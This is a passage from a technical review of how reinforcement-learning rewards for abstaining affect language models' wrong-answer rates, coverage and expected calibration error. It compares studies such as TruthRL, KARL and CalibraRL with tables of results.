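Models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates, as the two Gemini 3 models do. Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost as many questions right as its predecessor but only about half as many wrong (22% rather than 40%). Withholding answers at random could not have done this, because removing that many errors this way would also have cut the correct answers from 56% to about 31%. OpenAI's 2025 comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA found the same pattern, with a larger gap in error rates.

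A model can also give fewer wrong answers because it knows more, even if its tendency to guess changes little. On the first version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 24% of questions wrongly, and GPT-5 (high) answered 49% wrongly. Among the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about 73% and GPT-5 to 81%. If Claude Fable 5.1 had guessed as readily as GPT-5, its wrong-answer rate would have been only about 27%, so most of the difference comes from its answering more questions correctly.

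The ranking of the two leading models in the November table depends on λ, the penalty per error. On accuracy alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by about 9 points. It trails by 8 at λ = 1, and the two models tie at a λ of roughly 0.5. At λ = 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2, because Claude Fable 5.1's 22 errors per 100 questions would cancel nearly all of its 68 correct answers.

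The hallucination rate alone is a poor measure of how useful a model is. In September, the lowest rate in Jackson and colleagues' benchmark was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model that knows very little can reach such a rate by abstaining on nearly every question. In November, the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, along with the highest net score.

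None of these figures strictly measures how often a model is confidently wrong, because the benchmark doesn't record a probability for each answer. The instruction to answer only when confident makes a wrong answer stronger evidence of confident error than it would be on a test that rewards guessing. But the results can't show whether Claude Fable 5.1 would have stated 55% or 99% confidence in its wrong answers.

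### Answer keys, false premises and longer conversations

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also raise a model's measured error rate. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reports that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on the benchmark at release. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found incorrect reference answers and an uneven spread of topics in SimpleQA, and replaced it with 1,000 filtered and corrected questions. A faulty answer key matters more when wrong answers are penalized. With λ = 1, marking a correct answer wrong lowers the model's score by two points, because the model loses a point instead of gaining one.

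Even recent models have high error rates on questions with false premises. BullshitBench contains 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45% of them, and that GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, objected to about 35%. With only 100 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

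Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. HalluHard tests three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 of about 60% without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search reduced the share of wrong references from 38.6% to 7% and the share of claims that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%, so many of the remaining errors were in claims that cited a real source. These rates are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, which asks for one short answer per question and counts abstentions separately.

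### Why a low error rate does not reveal the training reward

Laboratories rarely disclose whether they penalised wrong answers in training, so we can't tell from these results what an error penalty does. A penalty could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower error rate, but so could fine-tuning examples that show when to abstain. The system prompt in AbstentionBench raised abstention without any training. Tom's Hardware relays Google's claim that Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer unsupported statements than Gemini 4 Argon, but the article does not describe the rewards used in training.

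GPT-5.5's 37% wrong-answer rate does not prove that OpenAI trained it on correctness alone. Training may have included a penalty for wrong answers that was too small to affect many answers, or that applied only to subjects such as mathematics and did not carry over to factual recall. A model that overestimates its own accuracy would also keep answering under a moderate penalty.

Developers now have more reason to reduce wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine evaluations in the firm's overall Intelligence Index, including AA-Omniscience, whose net score ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked of mainstream benchmarks.

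## How do abstention rewards change wrong answers and coverage?

With open models, researchers can isolate the effect of an error penalty by training two copies of a model that differ only in the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. A correct answer earned +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to an error penalty of λ = 1 and an answering threshold of 0.5. A larger language model graded the answers.

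On CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama initially got 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong, and abstained on 8%. After training with the abstention reward, it got 57% right and 19% wrong, and abstained on 24%. A copy that Wei and colleagues trained on correctness alone got 60% right and 40% wrong, and almost never abstained. Compared with correctness-only training, the abstention reward therefore halved the wrong-answer rate and lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

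### Errors that became abstentions and errors that became correct answers

A model can give fewer wrong answers by declining questions it used to get wrong or by learning to answer them correctly. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* separates the two by comparing each question before and after training. If the model answered every question at first, then

fall in wrong answers = declined questions it had got wrong + (answers corrected − answers broken),

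where a broken answer is one that was right before training and wrong afterwards.

Most studies publish only the overall shares of wrong, abstained and correct answers, which show the net change. For Llama on CRAG, the wrong share fell by 24 points while the abstained share rose by 16 and the correct share by 8, so about a third of the net fall in wrong answers came from extra correct answers. Wei and colleagues also tested the models without documents, on CRAG and three other question sets. In those tests, Llama's average wrong-answer rate fell by 33 points and its abstention rate rose by 34, so nearly all of the fall came from abstaining.

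A likely reason is that training can teach a model to use documents in its prompt better but can't easily supply facts the model never learned. Correctness-only training raised Llama's average accuracy by 14.5 points with documents and 4.6 points without them.

In one experiment, the abstention reward did not visibly contribute to the drop in wrong answers. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Granite 3.3 2B on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with rewards of +1, −0.25 and −1 (λ = 0.6). The model's wrong-answer rate fell from 54% to 34% because it became better at mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, and it abstained on virtually no problems before or after training.

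### Correct answers lost per error avoided

We can compare these rewards by dividing the fall in correct answers by the fall in wrong ones. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model lost one correct answer for every two errors it avoided. With a penalty of λ per wrong answer, the change raises the model's score if the ratio is below λ. For comparison, a model that is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time would lose four correct answers per error avoided if it withheld answers at random.

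The ratio also depends on the baseline. Comparing the trained model with the starting model shows the overall change, including any accuracy gained from practice. Comparing the trained model with a copy rewarded only for correctness isolates the effect of the abstention reward.

Three other studies provide further evidence:

- Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They trained a separate copy at each of six penalties from 0 to 20, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation.
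- Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. They compared TruthRL's fixed reward with their own method, KARL, which changes the reward from question to question.
- Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, started from TruthRL's reward and adjusted how strongly training encourages or discourages abstention on each question.

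The table converts each reward to λ. Shares are the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, in that order. MedMCQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice test outside the training data.

| Study, model and test | λ | Starting model | After training | Correct lost per error avoided, against starting model | Against correctness-only training |
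|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 8B, CRAG with documents | 0.33 | 49 / 44 / 8 | 58 / 27 / 15 | none lost | 0.21 |
| Same | 1 | 49 / 44 / 8 | 57 / 19 / 24 | none lost | 0.18 |
| Same | 3 | 49 / 44 / 8 | 51 / 16 / 34 | none lost | 0.41 |
| Llama 8B, four tests without documents | 1 | 32 / 53 / 15 | 31 / 21 / 49 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 7B, four tests without documents | 1 | 23 / 61 / 16 | 19 / 13 / 69 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
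| Gao and colleagues, Llama 8B, NaturalQuestions, fixed reward | 1 | 39 / 55 / 6 | 35 / 12 / 54 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Llama 8B, ARC-Challenge, fixed reward | 1 | 82 / 18 / 0 | 72 / 10 / 18 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Qwen 7B, NaturalQuestions, fixed reward | 1 | 23 / 45 / 33 | 12 / 5 / 83 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Llama 8B, NaturalQuestions, KARL | varies | 39 / 55 / 6 | 43 / 17 / 41 | none lost | 0.50 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen 1.7B, logic puzzles | 1 | not given | 78 / 3 / 20 | not given | 0.5–0.7 |
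| Same | 5 | not given | 66 / 1 / 34 | not given | 1.2 |
| Same | 20 | not given | 0 / 0 / 100 | not given | 5.2 |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B, MedMCQA | 0.6 | 45 / 49 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 | none lost | not given |
| Same | 1 | 45 / 49 / 7 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 0.70 | not given |
| Same | 1.9 | 45 / 49 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.92 | not given |
| Qwen 4B, MedMCQA | 1 | 65 / 27 / 7 | 56 / 27 / 16 | errors almost unchanged | not given |
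| Same | 1.9 | 65 / 27 / 7 | 48 / 10 / 41 | 1.02 | not given |
| Granite 2B, MATH | 0.6 | 46 / 54 / 0 | 66 / 34 / 0 | none lost | not given |
| Pan and colleagues, Llama 8B and Qwen 8B, AbstentionBench | 1, reweighted | not given | not given | not given | not given |

Some shares do not add up to 100% because of rounding. The correctness-only copy in the logic-puzzle experiment got about 84% right and 16% wrong. Jha and colleagues tested on about 100 questions, so their shares have a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points.

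With the fixed reward at λ = 1, models usually lost less than one correct answer per error avoided, so the reward raised net score, as designed. On ARC-Challenge, however, Llama lost 1.23 correct answers per error avoided, and its net score fell from about 64 to 62. Its abstentions were still far better targeted than random ones, which would have lost about 4.5 correct answers per error avoided, but it abstained on too many questions.

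On NaturalQuestions, the accuracy lost to the fixed reward depends on the baseline. Compared with the starting Llama model, the fixed reward reduced wrong answers by 44 percentage points and correct answers by only 4. But the copy trained only for correctness reached 56% accuracy, against 35% with the fixed reward. Most of that gap is accuracy that the model could have gained in training.

### Raising the penalty

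Mohamadi and colleagues' copies of the model went steadily from answering every puzzle to answering none as the penalty λ rose. About 95% of the λ = 1 copy's answers were correct, compared with 84% for the λ = 0 copy. The λ = 10 copy was correct in more than 99% of its answers but abstained on about 40% of the puzzles. The λ = 20 copy abstained on all of them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) tries to explain this collapse theoretically.

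The model mostly abstained on puzzles it found difficult. Copies trained at penalties of 1, 2 and 5 declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, although the prompts did not label the difficulty. Even so, avoiding each further error meant losing more correct answers as the penalty rose. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 5 removed roughly 12 points of correct answers and 2.4 points of errors, or about five correct answers per error, which is close to the most worth losing at a penalty of 5.

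TruthRL shows a similar pattern on factual questions. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5, which increases λ from 1 to 3, Llama's rate of correct answers fell by another 6.1 percentage points and its error rate by another 3.6. They concluded that a reward of 0 gave the best balance, but their score weights errors and correct answers equally. If errors counted three times as much as correct answers, the model trained at λ = 3 would score 3.1 and the one trained at λ = 1 would score −1.6.

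A model sometimes abstains on questions it can answer. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 copy the same question again each time it abstained, up to 64 times. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, while its wrong-answer rate stayed below 8%. It solved most of the puzzles it had first declined, because a new attempt could follow a different line of reasoning. Asking again would probably help less with factual recall, where another attempt can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

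Mohamadi and colleagues argue that no single model can serve every risk preference. They scored each copy at every penalty. The λ = 0 copy did best when errors carried no penalty, averaging 0.84 points per question, but it averaged −2.36 when the penalty was 20 points per error. The λ = 10 copy did best at that penalty, averaging 0.56. They report that for any two copies, each beats the other at some penalty. The λ = 20 copy seems to be an exception, because it always abstains and so scores 0 at every penalty, while the λ = 5 copy always scored above 0. They attribute the pattern to limited parameters, which they say prevent a model from optimising for all risk preferences at once, so it must make one trade-off.

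The experiment shows that different penalties call for different behaviour, but not that limited capacity is the reason. The prompts didn't state the penalty, so even a model with unlimited capacity would have had to behave the same way at every penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) studies the separate question of whether one model can adapt when the prompt states the penalty, by training models with one or several stated thresholds per question.

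### Why the same penalty produces different results

A penalty of λ = 1 led to abstention rates from 16% to 83% in the table. Much of this variation reflects how many questions each model could answer. When a model is usually wrong, declining a question rarely sacrifices a correct answer. In Gao and colleagues' tests of Llama with the fixed reward, the cost per error avoided rose with the starting model's accuracy:

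| Test | Starting accuracy | Correct lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 39% | 0.09 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 56% | 0.42 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 72% | 0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82% | 1.23 |

Abstention rewards help most clearly on questions that a model can't answer. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method answered correctly, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained with an abstention reward abstained on 84.5% of the questions and got the other 15.5% wrong. A copy rewarded only for correctness got nearly all of them wrong.

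Wei and colleagues also tried identifying such questions in advance. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, rewarded abstention with +1. This reduced Llama's average wrong-answer rate with documents from 48% to 38% when added to correctness-only training, but made almost no difference when added to the fixed three-value reward, leaving the rate at 19%. They suggest that the labels identifying these questions became outdated as the model improved.

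Larger models kept more of their correct answers. Wei and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 at λ = 1 and tested them on CRAG with documents:

| Model size | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45% → 38% | 45% → 16% | 10% → 46% |
| 7 billion | 49% → 50% | 38% → 17% | 13% → 32% |
| 32 billion | 56% → 58% | 27% → 18% | 17% → 24% |

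All three ended with similar wrong-answer rates, but the smallest reached its rate only by declining nearly half of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model trained, reduced its wrong-answer rate on the same test from 26% to 17% and lost less than 1 point of accuracy.

Jha and colleagues also attribute the difference between their two models to size. At λ = 1, the 2-billion-parameter Granite abstained on 78% of the medical questions and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen on 16%. But the models also come from different families and started at different accuracies, 45% for Granite and 65% for Qwen. Because Granite got less than half of its answers right, it would score higher by always abstaining than by always answering, whatever its size.

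The choice of grader can matter as much as the penalty. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based grader during training, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and answered almost none correctly. They attribute the difference to the language-model grader's better handling of partly correct answers and small errors. If a grader rejects correct answers because of their wording, the model's measured chance of being right falls, and abstaining has the higher expected reward on more questions.

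### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reward an abstention only if the model produces one. Granite almost never abstained on MATH, so Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples containing "I don't know". In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". In another, called R-Tuning, they replaced the correct answers only for questions that the model had got wrong. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning at λ = 0.33.

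After training with the random version, Granite got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Compared with the starting model, it lost 0.39 correct answers for each error avoided. After R-Tuning, it got 21% right and 34% wrong, and abstained on 44%, losing 1.2 correct answers for each error avoided. If the starting model had abstained at random, it would have lost only about 0.85.

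This is surprising because R-Tuning bases its examples on what the model can answer. Jha and colleagues suggest that it taught the model to abstain too much. After this stage, the model responded "I don't know" about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% in the random version, and reinforcement learning could not restore the lost accuracy.

Supervised training can also change how a model responds to the reward. On MedMCQA at λ = 1, Granite abstained on 78% of the questions without supervised training, 73% after the random version and 7% after R-Tuning. The R-Tuning result contrasts with MATH, where Granite abstained on 96% of the problems at the same penalty. A penalty that worked in one training run may therefore produce a very different result in another.

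### Reduced exploration and adaptive rewards

A model that abstains too early can stop learning to answer, because reinforcement learning improves accuracy by reinforcing correct samples and a model that declines a hard question produces none. Gao and colleagues found that early in training, many groups of sampled responses contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and that these made up most of the groups that influenced abstention. If seven of eight responses are wrong and one is "I don't know", GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65. Group normalisation makes this value the same for any positive penalty on wrong answers, so reducing the penalty doesn't weaken the push toward abstention in these groups.

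KARL is designed to delay this push. If at least one response in a group is correct, correct answers earn +1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors −1. In the first stage of training, KARL uses this reward for half of the questions and a correctness-only reward for the rest, so that the model keeps trying to answer. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question.

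The second stage can reward abstention only if the model still abstains sometimes after the first. When Gao and colleagues used only correctness rewards in the first stage, Llama stopped abstaining entirely, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward. Llama finished with 55.5% of its answers right and 44.5% wrong.

The full method gave Llama more correct answers on NaturalQuestions than the fixed reward did (43% against 35%) but also more errors (17% against 12%). It therefore scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 1.5 times the reward for a correct answer. With Qwen, KARL's net score at λ = 1 was lower than the fixed reward's (2 against 7). One reason for the extra errors is that KARL discourages abstention whenever a group contains at least one correct answer. With eight attempts, this happens about half the time even if each attempt has only an 8% chance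 of being right.

TIAR also uses each group's results, but it leaves the answering threshold at 0.5. It calculates advantages from the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1, then adds 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage, where p is the share of attempted answers that were correct. In a group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the abstention's advantage rises from +0.44 to +0.87. With five correct and two wrong instead, it falls from −0.44 to −0.87. In both cases, the added term strengthens the training signal without changing its direction.

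Pan and colleagues add this term after normalisation because changing the abstention reward itself also changed the group's average and standard deviation, which weakened the signal for correct answers on hard questions. When they changed the reward itself, average accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with the fixed reward.

The evidence that TIAR improves on the fixed reward is weak. For Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 score on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets and subsets, which is close to what chance would produce, and each result comes from a single training run. The F1 score combines the share of warranted abstentions that a model makes with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. Average accuracy was 72.6% for TIAR and 72.7% for the fixed reward.

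## What does an abstention reward do to expected calibration error?

An abstention reward, such as the one Wei and colleagues used, depends on whether a model answers and whether the answer is right, but not on the confidence it states, so it doesn't determine expected calibration error (ECE). ECE may still change after training if the model answers easier questions, gets more of them right, or happens to state different confidence levels.

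### Why one threshold leaves confidence open

In the ten-question example, the ideal model at λ = 1 earns the same expected score whatever confidence it states. About 80% of its answers are correct, so its ECE is about 0 if it always states 0.80, 0.19 if it always states 0.99, and 0.70 if it always states 0.10. The reward can therefore only train the model to judge whether its chance of being right, q, is above or below the answering threshold, t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) accordingly describes each fixed penalty as a single operating point.

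An abstention reward with a single threshold doesn't give a model a reason to state its exact chance of being correct, though combining many thresholds would. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model that states confidence p, with a rule that withholds its answer when p is below t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being correct is above t. If that chance is 0.7 and t is 0.5, stating 0.6, 0.7 or 0.99 earns the same expected reward of 0.40, because the model's answer is given in all three cases.

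Wu and colleagues then average the reward over every t from 0 to 1, whereas an abstention reward with one fixed penalty uses a single t. If the model states probability p, a correct answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one earns −p². When the true probability of being correct is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. For example, if q is 0.7, stating 0.6 earns 0.48 on average, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 and stating 0.99 earns about 0.41. The averaged reward is a calibration reward because it equals 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score.

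Tests of existing models also show that ECE can change greatly while confidence still predicts abstention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, depending on the model. Isotonic calibration, which maps each stated value to an accuracy estimated from separate questions and never reverses the order of two values, cut ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. The adjusted values still predicted when each model would abstain. The original values were therefore informative even though they did not match accuracy, and an abstention reward does not correct that mismatch.

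### Abstention changes which answers ECE measures

ECE can also fall without any change in the confidence a model states. Suppose a model decides ideally when to answer the ten questions but states 0.9 confidence in every answer. Its ECE is then the absolute difference between 0.9 and its selective accuracy. The table compares this model with one that always states 0.6. The table uses expected accuracies, so it ignores chance variation.

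| Penalty λ | Questions answered | Selective accuracy | ECE if the model always states 0.9 | ECE if it always states 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.587 | 0.313 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.803 | 0.097 | 0.203 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.880 | 0.020 | 0.280 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.035 | 0.335 |

The first model seems to go from badly overconfident to nearly calibrated, although its confidence reports never changed. For the second model, ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.20 at λ = 1 while expected errors fall from 4.13 to 1.18. Abstention raises selective accuracy, which moves it closer to an overconfident model's confidence and further from an underconfident model's. Most language models are overconfident, so their ECE on answered questions will usually fall when they abstain well.

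In both cases, whether the model answers depends on information about each question that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. ECE would be zero at every penalty if the model gave, with each answer, its exact chance of being right. If abstention depended on stated confidence alone, it would remove whole confidence levels without changing accuracy at the remaining levels.

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) uses this effect deliberately. It describes a predictor that is perfectly calibrated on one group of inputs and off by a fixed amount on the rest. If it is off by 0.3 and the groups are the same size, the overall calibration error is 0.15. Accepting only inputs from the first group reduces the error to zero without changing the predictor. However, *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) warns that calibration on the accepted inputs is a separate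 goal from accuracy on them, and that pursuing calibration can lower accuracy.

Question difficulty has the same effect on real data. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward for correctness alone, and it states 85–100% confidence on every question. On SimpleQA it gets 12% of the questions right and has an ECE of 0.88. On TriviaQA the figures are 62% and 0.38, and on CommonsenseQA, an easier multiple-choice set, they are 91% and 0.09. The model looks better calibrated on CommonsenseQA than a copy trained with a calibration reward, whose ECE is 0.30. Damani and colleagues call this apparent calibration spurious, because the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50, against 0.73 for the copy). Abstaining on hard questions also leaves an easy test set, on which uniformly high confidence looks well calibrated for the same reason.

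### Three conventions for counting abstentions

When researchers calculate ECE, they most commonly leave out the declined questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that ECE compares the model's confidence in an answer with whether that answer is correct, and an abstention contains no answer.

Its experiment also shows that the confidence a model reports after abstaining is hard to interpret. The prompt told fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 if they gave no factual answer. The models reported exactly 0 after 6.9% to 79.6% of their abstentions, with a median of 35.6%. Otherwise, eleven of the models mostly wrote 1, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly wrote values such as 0.95–0.98, which plausibly express confidence in the decision to abstain.

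A second convention keeps abstentions in the total and treats each one as a wrong answer given at zero confidence. An abstention then adds no calibration error but still counts as a question. As long as no real answer falls in the lowest confidence bin,

ECE over all questions = coverage × ECE on answered questions.

*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that a model can therefore halve its apparent ECE over all questions by halving its coverage. A model that abstains on every question would score 0. For the example model that always states 0.6, raising λ from 1 to 9 increases ECE on answered questions from 0.20 to 0.34 but lowers ECE over all questions from 0.12 to 0.07.

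Expected calibration error (ECE) can still mislead at low coverage when abstentions are left out of the calculation. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.089 on the questions it answered, but it answered only 15. The paper attributes the low ECE to aggressive filtering. With so few answers, chance could also change the ECE considerably.

The zero-confidence convention works even less well if the evaluator counts some abstentions as correct. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a method that assigned zero confidence to its abstentions had an ECE of about 0.14 in two test conditions and 0.95 in two others. The paper explains that in one of the high-ECE conditions, models were right to abstain but reported low confidence, which counts as severe underconfidence in the ECE calculation. *RefusalBench* (2025) asks for confidence in refusals as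 well as answers and calculates ECE separately for each, which avoids mixing the two.

The third convention, forced-answer evaluation, requires an answer to every question, so there are no abstentions to count. In the ten-question example, forced-answer ECE at every penalty is 0.31 for the model that always states 0.9 and 0.01 for the one that always states 0.6. It is correct that ECE stays constant, because neither model changed its confidence reports. The second model's ECE is low, but its constant confidence still doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

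| Convention | What a lower ECE supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions only | Confidence matches accuracy more closely on the answers that users receive | Whether the model's confidence changed or it only answered easier questions |
| Abstentions as zero-confidence errors | Users meet less calibration error per question asked | Whether the remaining answers are better calibrated |
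| Forced answers to the same questions | Confidence and accuracy match more closely on a fixed test | Whether confidence improved or accuracy rose, and how the model behaves when it may abstain |

### A direct test with forced answers

Damani and colleagues compared an abstention reward with other rewards on a forced-answer test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Two-thirds of these lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so the model had good reason to abstain on many of them. Under the abstention reward, a correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, which is equivalent to λ = 1. At test time, they prompted the model never to abstain and gave it both necessary paragraphs.

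The table compares this model, called Abstention-RL, with the base model, a copy trained on correctness alone and two models trained with calibration rewards. One started from the correctness-only copy and was then trained only on its analysis of uncertainty and its stated confidence. The other was trained with RLCR, the paper's own method, which rewards both correctness and accurate confidence. The last column gives the average ECE over six question sets from outside the training data.

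| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Calibration reward on confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Correctness and calibration (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

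The abstention reward cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.31, a drop of 0.22, while accuracy rose by 22 percentage points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which puts average stated confidence at about 0.93 both before and after training. The whole drop in ECE would then come from answering more questions correctly.

The abstention reward improved calibration slightly compared with correctness-only training. The two models had almost the same accuracy, but ECE was 0.06 lower with the abstention reward on HotpotQA and 0.11 lower on the other question sets. By the same calculation, correctness-only training raised average confidence from 0.93 to 1.00, and the abstention reward seems mainly to have avoided this increase. Part of the difference may also come from the test prompts. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only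 model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other sets, with no further training.

An ECE of 0.31 is still high. If the model had stated 0.62, its overall accuracy, for every answer, its ECE would have been 0 and its Brier score about 0.24, instead of 0.32. Its confidence became somewhat better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.61. The model with a calibration reward on its confidence alone had a much lower ECE but an AUROC of only 0.53. The abstention reward therefore looks much worse than the calibration reward on ECE but better on AUROC, so reporting only one of the two metrics would be misleading.

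Damani and colleagues give two reasons for the weak calibration. First, the reward trains the model only to judge whether its internal confidence is above the threshold, not to make finer estimates. This follows from the reward itself and fits the combination of better ranking and poor calibration. Second, the model explores difficult questions less, which would limit both its reasoning and what it learns about its own accuracy. There is little sign of lost reasoning ability, because the model's forced-answer accuracy was within a point of the correctness-only copy's, but it could still have had less practice at judging difficult questions.

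The main objection to this test is that the "never abstain" prompt takes the model outside its training. The model had learned to decline hard questions, but the test required it to answer them and give a numerical confidence. It had never been trained to state its confidence, whereas RLCR was trained to do so throughout. The correctness-only model is a fairer comparison because it also had no training in stating confidence, although it had no learned tendency to abstain for the prompt to override.

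The 0.31 may therefore overstate the calibration error that users would see if the model could abstain. A test that allowed abstention couldn't replace the forced-answer test, because it would bring back the selection effect. Researchers could learn more by running both tests and splitting the forced answers by whether the model normally answers or declines the question. If most of the error came from questions it normally declines, the error would matter less in ordinary use. Damani and colleagues report only the combined figures.

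### Calibration error before and after training

A more recent study, *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measured ECE only on answered questions. It trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer from retrieved Wikipedia passages or say "I don't know", and adjusted the rewards for both answering and abstaining. A correct answer earns 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −1 − 0.5c², where c, the model's confidence, is the average probability it assigns to the tokens in its response. The reward for a wrong answer therefore falls from −1 at zero confidence to −1.5 at full confidence.

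Zhang and colleagues use the other sampled answers to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on a question is below 50%. The reward for abstaining rises with this probability, from −0.5 to 0.5. With two correct answers and five wrong ones, the probability is about 0.86 and the reward is about 0.36.

ECE fell in all six combinations of model and question set, by 30.8% on average. The table also includes coverage, calculated from the paper's shares of correct and wrong answers. This calculation assumes that the untrained models were tested with the same prompt throughout.

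| Model and test | Coverage | Selective accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NaturalQuestions | 64% → 39% | 43% → 69% | 0.318 → 0.193 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 75% → 76% | 68% → 80% | 0.147 → 0.133 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 52% → 36% | 39% → 57% | 0.433 → 0.348 |
| Qwen, NaturalQuestions | 80% → 54% | 43% → 56% | 0.444 → 0.266 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 83% → 79% | 69% → 80% | 0.239 → 0.172 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 60% → 45% | 43% → 59% | 0.513 → 0.338 |

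Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as improved confidence calibration on answered questions. The answers users receive are better calibrated, but this doesn't show that the models became less overconfident. For Llama on NaturalQuestions, accuracy on answered questions rose by 26 percentage points, while ECE fell by 0.125. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have risen from about 0.75 to 0.88. The same calculation gives higher average confidence after training in four of the six cases. In the other two, Qwen on NaturalQuestions and HotpotQA, average confidence fell by about 4 and 2 points, while accuracy on answered questions rose by 14 and 16.

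Most of the drop in ECE therefore came from higher accuracy on the answered questions. Coverage fell substantially in four cases, so part of that gain probably came from declining hard questions. Llama's results on TriviaQA suggest that ECE changes little when coverage stays the same, since it hardly moved there even though selective accuracy rose by 12 points.

The study also can't isolate the effect of the abstention reward, because the reward for answering includes a confidence penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained versions without that penalty and with TruthRL's fixed reward, but reported only accuracy and abstention measures for them. They also measured confidence as token probability, so the results don't show how the confidence a model states in words or numbers would change.

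### What to report

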